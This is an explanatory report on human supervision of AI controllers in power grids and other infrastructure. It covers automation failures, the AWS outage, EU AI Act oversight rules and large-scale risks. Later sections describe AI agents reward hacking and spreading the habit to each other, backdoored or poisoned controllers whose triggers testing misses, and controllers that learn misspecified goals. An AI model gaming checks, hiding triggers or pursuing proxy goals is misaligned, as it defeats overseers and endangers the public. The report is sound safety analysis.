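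Bainbridge argues that the right response to a failure depends on whether the process can stop. If shutting down is simple and cheap, it should happen automatically. If the process can't simply stop, as with an aircraft in flight or a power grid, someone or something must stabilise it. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the damage would be unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the system. If there are a few minutes to respond, operators can gain time with actions they have practised until they need little thought.

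### Fourteen hours at Amazon Web Services

An October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power to other companies, shows how long a real takeover can last, even for skilled engineers who know the system. The outage hit AWS's northern Virginia region and began in conventional automation, without AI. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains what went wrong.

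DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services rely on. Computers find it through DNS, the internet's directory of network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new list of addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the lists into effect. On the night of 19 October, they interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the current one and started work, but ran unusually slowly.
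2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer lists, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and overwrote the new list with its old one. Its earlier check was by now out of date.
4. The second Enactor cleaned up old lists, including the one that had just come into use.

The entry was now empty, so computers could no longer find the database. The deletion also blocked every Enactor from making further updates, so the automation could not repair itself and engineers had to step in.

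| Pacific time | Event | Time since start |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB becomes unreachable | 0 |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers trace the outage to DNS | 50 minutes |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes restore important internal tools | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the DNS information | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers start restarting the software that manages servers | 4 hours 26 minutes |
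| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off an automatic failover | 9 hours 48 minutes |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends | 14 hours 32 minutes |

In an update on the day of the outage, Amazon put the diagnosis at 12:26, which would mean it took 38 minutes. Either figure is far longer than the four minutes in the invented grid example. The outage was easy to notice because connections failed at once. Diagnosis took longer because the engineers had to find an interaction between programs that had each followed their rules, and the outage had damaged some of the engineers' tools.

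Repairing the original fault did not end the outage. While the database was down, the software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its connections to them. When it tried to restore them, it made so many attempts at once that they expired before finishing, and new attempts joined the queue. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this. Engineers tried several measures before clearing the backlog by limiting new work and restarting selected machines. A grid supervisor who has corrected the AI's mistake may also face a system in a state that nobody has practised recovering from.

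A later problem came from automation meant to protect customers. Health checks repeatedly marked working equipment as faulty, then healthy again, and the failover system took capacity out of service. Monitoring detected this at 6:52, but engineers didn't resolve it until 2 hours 44 minutes later, when they switched the failover off at 9:36.

AWS also turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it fixed the fault. It could do so because a directory entry keeps working for a while if nobody changes it. Grid operators could not leave generators at fixed settings in the same way.

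This incident is evidence against any plan that assumes experts will understand an unfamiliar failure within minutes. It doesn't establish a typical recovery time for an AI controller, because it is a single case from one company, and cloud software is in some respects more complicated than the controls of a power grid.

### Drills, manual practice and adjustable autonomy

Simulator training is the most obvious remedy. Sharma and Pursiainen call for substantial investment in it, along with exercises, but do not test its effect. The 2014 meta-analysis could not measure that effect either, because none of its 18 studies exposed participants to an automation failure during training.

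According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. She says drills should also teach general problem-solving, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Operators who have learned only to follow procedures will struggle when no procedure fits, as happened with AWS's server software. She adds that drills have to stay separate from normal operation, because operators would stop trusting the real system if engineers made it fail more often to keep them alert.

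Training is also expensive. Bainbridge observes that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because it gives operators the least practice. An infrastructure company that adopts AI to cut staff costs may be reluctant to pay for this training.

A second remedy is to let people run the system by hand for a short period in each shift. A grid supervisor might dispatch one region for half an hour on a quiet afternoon while the AI handles the rest. Bainbridge recommended something similar, based on how skills decay. This would keep operators' knowledge current and show managers who needs more training. But running part of the grid on a quiet afternoon gives little practice for storms, and some tasks, such as sending hundreds of instructions in a few minutes, can't be done by hand.

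The available experiment on alternating between manual and automatic control is not very encouraging. In *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a thesis, 30 people ran a simulated control task while watching a gauge. The researcher varied how much the computer did and how the time was split between manual and automatic control. The split changed how hard people felt they were working and how well they watched the gauge, but it affected their awareness and their performance in the main task much less than the amount of automation did. The experiment could not measure the loss of skill over years, which manual practice is mainly supposed to prevent.

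Adjustable autonomy goes further by varying how much the AI may do as conditions change. A grid company might let its controller act alone on normal days and require approval when forecasts are unreliable. This could help if the switch comes early enough for the supervisor to learn what is going on. If the AI hands back control just as it gets into difficulty, the supervisor gets the hardest cases with the least preparation, as Bainbridge feared. Each change of level is also another transfer of control that can cause confusion over who is in charge.

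Some researchers have hoped that keeping automation at a moderate level would give most of the benefits while keeping people involved. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* found that few studies had tested this systematically and that their results were mixed. The later meta-analysis found no threshold below which automation improved routine performance without making people worse at taking over. If that is right, a company has to decide how much routine performance it will give up in order to keep supervisors able to take over.

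### Does human approval do better?

Having a person approve every action before it happens may not solve these problems, because people who receive advice from a machine tend to rely on it too much. This tendency, called automation bias, leads them both to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine hasn't pointed out. Endsley explains part of it as anchoring, in which people start from the AI's recommendation and look for reasons to agree or disagree instead of judging the situation afresh.

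Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, showed a related effect when experienced controllers used a program that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The controllers performed better and had less work when the program was reliable, but when it was imperfect, they detected a particular conflict better without it. The program was only a decision aid, so people can come to depend on automation even when they make the decisions themselves.

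Rare faults also cause the same problem for a human approver as for an automatic checker. If one proposal in 10,000 is faulty, someone who reviews 60 an hour will see a faulty one about every 167 hours, or once in four working weeks. If this person rejects 90 per cent of the faulty proposals and 1 per cent of the sound ones, fewer than one rejection in 100 will be correct. Colleagues will mostly see the approver holding up good decisions, and approving everything would look more efficient for weeks at a time.

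Careful review can also make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which people did worse with a computer's help because they made the decisions themselves anyway and then had to check the computer's.

Some evidence favours keeping the final decision with a person. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a flight experiment in which a computer found and identified targets. In one condition the pilot controlled weapon release, and in another the computer did the whole task. Pilots who kept the final decision responded faster to a separate monitoring task. This suggests that having to decide keeps people more alert, though the pilots did not have to make dozens of routine approvals an hour.

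The meta-analysis suggests that it matters who chooses the action. If so, an operator who approves the AI's single proposal is not much better prepared to take over than a supervisor, because the AI has made the choice in both cases. An operator who works out a remedy from the AI's analysis is better prepared to continue if the AI fails. The approver's main advantage over a supervisor is that a faulty action can't take effect while the approver is distracted.

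Approval might work better if operators wrote down their own remedy before they saw the AI's. They would avoid anchoring on its proposal and keep in practice. A disagreement between the two remedies would also be more informative than a click of approval. But operators would then need as much time as they would without the AI, so a control room could do this only for a small sample of decisions, or for decisions that can wait hours.

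## What the law and sector rules require of supervision

A company that wants to supervise its AI controller instead of approving every action also needs the law to allow it. The most detailed general law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which places its heaviest duties, including human oversight, on AI systems it classes as high-risk.

### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as "safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. They are on the list because a failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt social and economic life (Recital 55).

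In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) redefined a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. According to a recital, a system meant solely for purposes such as automation, efficiency or better performance has no safety function.

The wording about failure could matter a great deal for AI controllers. A program that redispatches generators purely to save money has no safety purpose, but a series of bad commands could overload lines and black out a city. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, interprets the Commission's guidance as covering such systems because of the harm a malfunction could cause.

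The guidance on infrastructure is narrower. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count a system as high-risk only if it performs one of six protective functions, such as detecting dangerous conditions, limiting physical damage or supervising another safety system. They exclude systems that merely inform, support or optimise. On that reading, the redispatch program is not high-risk unless it is also meant to relieve overloads. The draft came out two months before the new definition and is not binding. In *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected the final version by the end of 2026. Whether the exclusion for optimising systems will stand is an important open question, because saving money is a common reason to adopt an AI controller.

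The table applies the draft to several systems. The first two rows are the Commission's own examples, and the others are inferences from its criteria.

| System | High-risk under point 2? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that warns a grid control room of a coming outage | No | It doesn't act by itself and is one precaution among several |
| AI that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
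| AI that switches power lines by itself to relieve overloads | Probably | It limits physical damage through its own actions |
| AI that cools a data centre to save energy | Probably not | Its purpose is efficiency, and other controls protect the equipment |
| AI that runs a column in a chemical plant | No | Point 2 does not list chemical production |

The Commission's examples are not always consistent. It classifies one AI system that looks for anomalies in grid data as high-risk because the system supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability. It does not classify two others that also look for anomalies as high-risk, because operators check the results or have other safeguards.

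Point 2 applies only if the government has formally designated the company using the system as a critical entity, so the same software can be high-risk at one grid company but not at another. It doesn't cover safety systems in nuclear energy production, because other laws do. The Act also exempts systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to matter little here, since a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than that (*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, 2026).

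Under the draft, companies should also consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm. Oddly, this means that a good independent checker and fallback make the AI less likely to count as a safety component, and without that classification the duty of human oversight does not apply. This seems reasonable for the collision risk of a train scheduler behind an interlock, but less so for a grid controller, whose checker may miss actions that are safe now but cause trouble hours later.

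### Railways and aviation

Point 2 leaves out railways and aviation, which come under a separate rule for products. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that rule makes an AI system high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself the product, and the product is covered by certain EU laws and needs a third-party assessment.

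However, only a few articles of the Act apply directly to rail and aviation products, and the article on human oversight is not one of them. The European Parliament and Council expect the laws of each sector to adopt matching requirements "in due course". An AI system that reschedules trains could therefore be high-risk even though the Act itself does not require human oversight of it. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same group. Euronews (2026) reports that Siemens and ASML lobbied for the change, and that consumer advocates were suspicious of the narrower scope.

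*Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes the agency's rulemaking task to bring the Act's high-risk requirements into aviation rules. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the first proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to each area of aviation.

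### What Article 14 asks of a supervisor

Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the people assigned to this must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
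- remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 does not require a person to approve an infrastructure system's actions before they take effect. It provides for operators to reverse something that has already happened or stop a system that is already running. It requires prior confirmation only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The article also ties the strength of oversight to a system's "level of autonomy", which assumes that some high-risk systems will have more autonomy than others.

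Full AI-based control under supervision is therefore compatible with Article 14. Sharma and Pursiainen go further, saying the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. That is true of individual actions, such as balancing within milliseconds, where protection comes mostly from limits that the system cannot override. But Article 26 of the Act requires the company using a high-risk system to assign oversight to competent people with the authority to carry it out. A high-risk controller that nobody is responsible for watching would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

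Some supervised designs would also have trouble meeting Article 14. In the earlier ferry example, the supervisor could change the rescheduling system's priorities but could not reverse individual decisions. If Article 14 applied to that system, that control would probably not be enough, because the supervisor must be able to override the output "in any particular situation".

The stop button requirement is awkward for a power grid, where a safe state has to include a working fallback. The button alone would not have helped in the earlier example of the frozen meter.

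It is also unclear how an authority would check whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist could confirm that the control room has an override command and that its staff have attended a course on automation bias, but only an experiment could show how often they use the command in time. Because people are poor at noticing rare faults, a control room could easily pass the checklist even if its staff often failed to override in time.

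### When the duties begin

Article 14 did not yet bind any infrastructure company in December 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in Annex III, including electricity and water | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
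| Already in use before the new date | | Only after a significant change in design |
| Already in use, intended for public authorities | | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for existing systems covers a whole type and model, so a manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a grid controller in November 2027 can go on selling identical units for years without meeting the new requirements. The meaning of "identical" is fairly clear for a conventional device, but an AI controller that retrains every day, as the one in the Trane tests did, keeps the same design while its behaviour changes. The amendment does not specify whether retraining can amount to a significant change in design.

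### Autonomy levels in aviation, nuclear power and telecoms

Sector bodies have written scales that describe supervision more precisely than the Act does, although they place it at different levels.

EASA sorts AI systems into three levels. At Level 1, the AI assists a person who decides. At Level 2, EASA allows systems to make decisions automatically "under the oversight of a human end user". Its 2024 guidance divides Level 2 into 2A, where the person directs the system and can cross-check every decision, and 2B, where the person supervises and can step in on any action. Level 3, which EASA (2026) calls "advanced automation", covers operations where the person is remote or absent. The air traffic system that splits sectors first and lets the supervisor revise the result would fit best at Level 2B.

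The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defined levels of AI autonomy in its AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027. At Level 1, the AI provides insights that do not affect the control or safety of the plant. At Level 2, it makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets and carries out each one. At Level 3, it decides and acts under human oversight, and at Level 4 it does so without it. This is the clearest of the scales because the change from human approval to supervision falls between Levels 2 and 3.

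Telecom companies use a six-level scale from the industry association TM Forum, from Level 0 (manual operation) to Level 5 (full autonomy). Like the four-step model of control, it classifies each task by whether people or systems perform it. People and systems share the decisions at Level 3, and systems make them at Level 4. At Level 3, systems can therefore act without approval in some areas of a network while engineers still decide in others.

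| Scale | Person decides or approves | Person supervises | No routine supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Level 1 | Level 2, most clearly 2B | Level 3, in part |
| US nuclear regulator | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| TM Forum | Levels 0 to 2, mostly | Level 3 in some areas, Level 4 generally | Level 5 |

In a nuclear plant, "Level 3" therefore means that a human supervises the machine. In aviation it means that the human may be absent, and in telecoms it means a mixture. A company that advertises Level 3 autonomy gives little information unless it also names the scale.

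None of these levels authorises the use of an AI system. The nuclear regulator calls its levels notional and uses them to anticipate how much scrutiny a proposal will need. TM Forum's scale helps companies measure their own progress. EASA's first proposed rules go only as far as Level 2, and its work on Level 3 was still a consultation paper in mid-2026. In a paper for the UN's aviation organisation, EASA says that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations, so a higher level requires more evidence.

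### Guidance for industrial control systems

In December 2025 the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, with partners from countries including Britain, Canada and Germany, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. The guidance is voluntary. The agencies ask companies to understand the risks of AI, use it only where there is a good case for it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

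It is more cautious about supervision than the AI Act. It holds people responsible for functional safety, recommends a human in the loop for important decisions, and warns that staff may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. It also strongly advises against letting large language models make safety decisions. A specialised controller like the one at ENEOS, with conventional safety systems around it, fits this advice much better than a chatbot that can operate valves.

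One of its technical recommendations is to prefer designs that send data out to the AI without giving it lasting access back into the control network, because an attacker could use the same route. This is hard to combine with AI control from outside the plant. An advisory tool can work this way because a person enters the commands, but Google's cooling controller sent its commands from the cloud and so needed a route back in. A company that wants direct AI control would have to run the AI inside the plant's network or guard the incoming route carefully, for example with an on-site check of each command.

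The international standard ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) covers whether people can control an automated AI system at all. Sharma and Pursiainen summarise its main concerns as observability, transfer of control, reaction to uncertainty and verification of controllability. This means people must be able to see the system's state, take control from it and know how it will behave during the handover, and someone must test all of this beforehand. The standard treats a transfer as a process that takes time or other resources, as the handover did in the frozen-meter example.

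From this and related ISO work, Sharma and Pursiainen infer that more autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. The timing is the demanding part, since a controller might meet this condition for a slow fault but not for a fast one. Engineers would therefore have to test it against the deadline for each kind of action it may take. The standard is also voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires it.

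### Control without a hand on the switch

These rules specify what a supervisor should be able to do, but not who is to blame when supervision fails. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that autonomous systems blur responsibility among designers, operators and owners. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that in air traffic, human operators, from flight planners to controllers, currently bear the ultimate responsibility for operational safety. Holding them responsible is less obviously fair once an AI, rather than the operators, makes the decisions.

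Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for keeping people responsible without having them approve each action. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The second, "tracing", requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility for its effects.

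Suppose a grid controller has to disconnect customers. It meets the tracking condition if it spares a hospital for the reason its operators would and adjusts when the hospital's backup generator fails, but not if it merely cuts the cheapest load. Tracing requires a named person who knew how the controller would choose which customers to disconnect, perhaps the manager who authorised it to do so.

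By this account, approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. An operator who approves an action without understanding it adds little, and a well-designed controller can be under meaningful control without anyone intervening. But both conditions are vague. People disagree about which reasons should count, and a company can always find someone with a rough idea of the system to sign for it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) tried to make the theory more practical in *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development*. They require, among other things, that a person's responsibility match their ability and authority to control the system.

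### The person nearest the accident

In practice, responsibility for an automated system often doesn't match control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the system's human operator to a car's crumple zone, the part built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the blame falls on the nearest person, who may have had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation.

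One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent it a signal to close. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although the panel had misled them.

A later accident shows how the law can produce the same result. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified them as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's automatic emergency braking to stay off while the computer was driving. The human supervisor was looking at a phone. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the supervisor later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The supervisor was partly to blame, but the company had relied on one person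 doing the dull job of watching for rare failures as a main safeguard.

The AI Act places its duties on the companies that build and use the system. It does not itself make the supervisor liable, but it does not protect them from a criminal charge, dismissal or an internal inquiry. It requires high-risk systems to log events, which could help show what a supervisor knew and when. A company could even cite its compliance with Article 14 as proof that the supervisor had every means to intervene.

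### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

Ben Green takes this worry further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After examining 41 policies, Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, so the policies give a false sense of security. Governments can then justify adopting flawed algorithms by saying that a human is watching, while the agencies and companies responsible for the flaws escape scrutiny. An online essay, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, similarly argues that Article 14 relies on human oversight without evidence that it works.

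For a power grid, the argument is that a company might put an unreliable controller into service because a supervisor can stop it, when nobody would have accepted the controller without one. If the supervisor then can't catch the controller's errors, the oversight rule has made the grid less safe.

Green's evidence comes from government decisions about people, such as those using risk scores in courts, and applies only partly to infrastructure. A grid supervisor can see within seconds that a line is overloaded, but it may never become clear whether a judge was right to overrule a risk score. Infrastructure companies also rely on relays, operating limits and fallbacks, so the supervisor is rarely the only safeguard. Still, the draft EU guidelines show that companies have legal reasons to think about how they describe their safeguards, and human supervision is easy to describe.

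Green's proposal keeps human oversight but requires an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public must be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead. For a grid company, this could mean running its own supervisors through simulated AI failures before giving the controller authority, and publishing how many failures they caught in time. This is close to the experimental end of the range of tests for Article 14. It would cost more than a checklist, but it would reveal which actions are too fast for anyone to supervise, so that engineers could limit those actions instead of relying on supervision.

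*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) names four things a person needs to oversee a system effectively: enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Article 14 covers the first by requiring override and stop functions, and the second by requiring that the person be able to understand and monitor the system. It barely addresses the other two, which depend more on working hours, training and incentives than on the AI's design.

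### A supervisor with 20 seconds

An invented case shows how the conditions work. During a storm, an AI controller moves power from one line to another. A repair crew had lowered the second line's rating that morning but entered the change in a maintenance log that the AI cannot read. The line is now overloaded, and a relay will disconnect it in 20 seconds. Reversing the switching takes four seconds, so the supervisor must decide by second 16. The supervisor is dealing with another alarm and doesn't see the AI's report until second 9, which leaves seven seconds to decide.

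| Condition | Did the supervisor meet it? |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Yes, until second 16. The reverse command works. |
| Access to knowledge | No. The screen shows the old rating, and the line looks safe. |
| Control over own actions | Doubtful. It is the eleventh hour of the shift, and two alarms are sounding. |
| Fitting intentions | Mostly. The supervisor wants to protect the grid, but managers have criticised earlier reversals as needless. |

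The supervisor does nothing, and the line disconnects. On paper, the company had met the most visible demands of Article 14, with a trained person, a live display and a working override. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, however, nobody was effectively overseeing this action, because the supervisor had no way to know it was wrong. Blaming the supervisor would make them a moral crumple zone. The outcome traces back to whoever kept the maintenance log separate from the AI's data, and to whoever let the controller take actions that leave only 20 seconds to correct them.

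The answer depends on the facts. Suppose the screen had shown the new rating, and the supervisor had been warned that the line was overloaded and had practised this exact reversal every month. Seven seconds might then have been enough, and a rested supervisor who ignored the warning would bear a real share of the blame. If the supervisor had taken the crew's call that morning and forgotten to pass on the new rating, they would also be partly responsible, but for an omission they had hours to correct.

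Requiring approval would have helped only if the supervisor had used the extra time to check the log. With the same screen and two alarms, they would probably have approved the switching and been recorded as the person who approved it.

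## How supervised AI control could fail on a large scale

The storm example ended with one disconnected line, which a grid that meets the (N-1) criterion should survive. A catastrophe, such as a national blackout lasting days, would require failures in many places at once, a failure that spreads, or one that people can't repair. No AI controller is known to have caused such a catastrophe, so any account of how it might happen is a projection. But many of the individual steps have happened, mostly in systems without AI.

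### Five controllers with the same fault

Suppose five neighbouring grid companies each run an AI controller, and each controller has a 1 per cent chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same year is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. If the companies use copies of one model, and a single fault disables every copy, the chance is one in 100. (The figures are invented.)

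| In a given year | Five independent controllers | Five copies with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| None fails | 95.1 per cent | 99 per cent |
| At least one fails | 4.9 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Three or more fail | About 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| All five fail | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |

Both columns average one failure every 20 years, but with copies, the failures all happen in the same year. A manager who compared track records would probably prefer the copies because they have more years without a failure, but that also means fewer small failures to learn from.

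The difference matters because grid companies rely on their neighbours in an emergency. Suppose three healthy grids can support two failed ones, but two can't support three. Three or more grids would fail together about once in 100,000 years with independent controllers, and about once in 100 years with copies of the same controller.

Real controllers would fall somewhere in between. Reliability engineers often estimate what fraction of a component's failures has a shared cause. If the fraction is a tenth, the chance that all five controllers fail is about 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000, which is 10 million times the independent figure. Buying from five suppliers therefore helps only to the extent that they use different data, simulators and cloud services. For example, controllers trained on the inaccurate models behind the 2023 blackout in Brazil would all have learned the same errors, even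 if different suppliers had built them.

Ordinary software has already failed on a large scale. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand.

A supervisor in one of the five control rooms sees only one grid. If the fault appears there first, that supervisor has to recognise it as a fault in the model rather than a local problem, and warn the other four before they meet the same conditions. A storm crossing the region might leave hours for this, but a bad update installed on all five grids at once would leave no time. Installing each update on one grid first and waiting is safer, although waiting a week won't reveal a fault that only a rare heatwave triggers.

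Controllers could also learn the same fault from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on about 20,000 AI agents that could see each other's work. Some agents cheated by getting their work past an automated check without doing the task properly. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Rejecting a cheat offered little protection, since 34 per cent of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. On a new task, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen no earlier work.

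If infrastructure agents behaved like this, a supervisor who blocked a bad action in one region would also have to keep the other agents from seeing it. Today's controllers for cooling systems and valves don't read each other's work, so the result applies more to proposed designs in which several agents negotiate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, mentions concerns about correlated failures among agents but reports little empirical evidence. It covers work published before December 2025, so it predates Vaid's experiments.

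### Cascades between electricity and communications

A single controller's failure could also spread. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are tightly coupled and whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another with too little slack for anyone to interrupt. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

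Sharma and Pursiainen apply this idea to AI in infrastructure. They point to electricity and communications as the networks through which a failure is most likely to escalate, because so much else depends on them. A simple formula shows why dependence matters. If each failure causes *r* further failures on average, the expected total from one initial failure is

1 ÷ (1 − *r*).

If each failure causes an average of *r* further failures, a single initial failure leads to an average total of five failures when *r* is 0.8, ten when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. At 1 or above, the cascade can grow until it has spread through the whole network. A grid controller that runs in a distant cloud adds a dependency, which raises *r* a little, and even a small increase could do great harm if *r* is already close to 1. A controller that relieves overloads before they spread lowers *r*, so AI could make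 cascades either more or less likely.

An invented case shows where people could break the chain:

| Time | What happens | What a supervisor would have to notice |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The AI switches the wrong line, and one region loses power. | The bad command, within seconds |
| 14:00 to 17:00 | Phone masts and data links in the region run on batteries. | That the batteries last three hours, so these sites need power first |
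| 17:00 | The batteries run out. A controller in the next region stops receiving data from the border and keeps using the last readings. | That the readings have stopped changing |
| 17:20 | The second region overloads and loses power. | By now, mainly that repair crews can't call the control room |

A supervisor has the best chance of interrupting the cascade in the three hours after the first blackout. But the grid supervisor may not know how long the phone company's batteries last, and the phone company may not know which masts the grid depends on. Somebody has to list those masts and their battery life before the emergency. The Iberian cascade was too fast to give a supervisor a comparable chance.

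The AI may also fail by doing nothing. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that in a truly new situation a system might freeze, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. A failure to act is harder for the supervisor to catch than a wrong command, because the log has no entry for a command that was never issued.

Perrow's argument is also a reason to doubt some remedies, because each added safety device can interact with the rest of the system in new ways, as the automatic failover did in the AWS outage. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control replied to Perrow that well-trained organisations can run such systems for years with few serious accidents. However, those organisations depend on constant practice, which full AI-based control tends to reduce.

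### An attack on the controller or its data

Sharma and Pursiainen describe two ways an attacker could cause a failure through the AI itself: poisoning the data it learns from, or planting a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. A controller with a backdoor works normally until the trigger appears, then issues harmful commands.

Testing is unlikely to reveal a well-hidden trigger. As a hypothetical example, if the trigger were a combination of readings that appears in one of every 10 billion simulated situations, a million tests would have only a one in 10,000 chance of including it. A long trial without incident, like the one at ENEOS, is good evidence against ordinary faults but very weak evidence against a backdoor.

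An attacker can also choose when to cause a failure. The figure of one bad year in 100 for the five grids was calculated by assuming that failures come at random. Someone who controlled a backdoor in all five copies could wait for the winter evening with the smallest reserves.

Once the controller acts on the trigger, the supervisor may have only seconds to respond, and the screen may look normal if the attacker has also falsified the readings. Most of the protection therefore has to come earlier, when the company checks where the training data came from and whether the installed model matches the approved copy. During an attack, the supervisor has the best chance of noticing it by using measurements from sensors that the AI doesn't use. Sharma and Pursiainen add that weak procedures can turn a minor manipulation into substantial harm, and that AI can also help defenders by detecting unusual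 behaviour.

The papers present poisoned controllers as a threat rather than something that has happened, but attackers have already struck conventional controls. In December 2015, they broke into the control systems of Ukrainian electricity distributors, opened circuit breakers remotely and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored the supply within hours by driving to substations and operating the equipment by hand. The same attack would have caused a much longer blackout at a company whose staff could no longer operate the equipment manually.

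### A good score for the wrong behaviour

A controller can also do harm while doing what its designers rewarded. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misspecification, where the goal people give an AI is an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment they cite, people's feedback on an AI's answers made it better at convincing them that it was right, but didn't make its answers correct more often.

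Suppose engineers reward a grid controller for reducing overloads and the cost of redispatch. It learns to switch lines constantly, because the reward doesn't account for the slight wear each switch causes to a circuit breaker.

| | Human operators | AI controller |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of each breaker | 50 a year | 10 a day |
| Time until it reaches its rated life of 2,000 uses | 40 years | 200 days |

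(The figures are again invented.) For 200 days, overloads and costs fall, but the controller is wearing out the breakers. Hundreds of them then approach the end of their lives at about the same time, and several fail to open during the next storm. The protective relays, an independent safeguard, detect the short circuits correctly, but they depend on the same breakers as the controller, so the damage spreads.

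The supervisor would have had more than six months to catch this, far longer than in the other examples, but with every figure on the screen improving, nothing would have prompted anyone to look. To find the problem, someone in the maintenance department would have had to compare how many times the breakers had switched with their rated life. A daily limit on switching would have prevented the problem, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand, as with the limits in the Trane tests.

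A controller can also learn the wrong goal even when the right one was specified, which Bengio and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained an AI agent in a game where it had to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. A grid controller might similarly learn that closing a certain line always helps, and keep closing it after a new power plant has made this dangerous.

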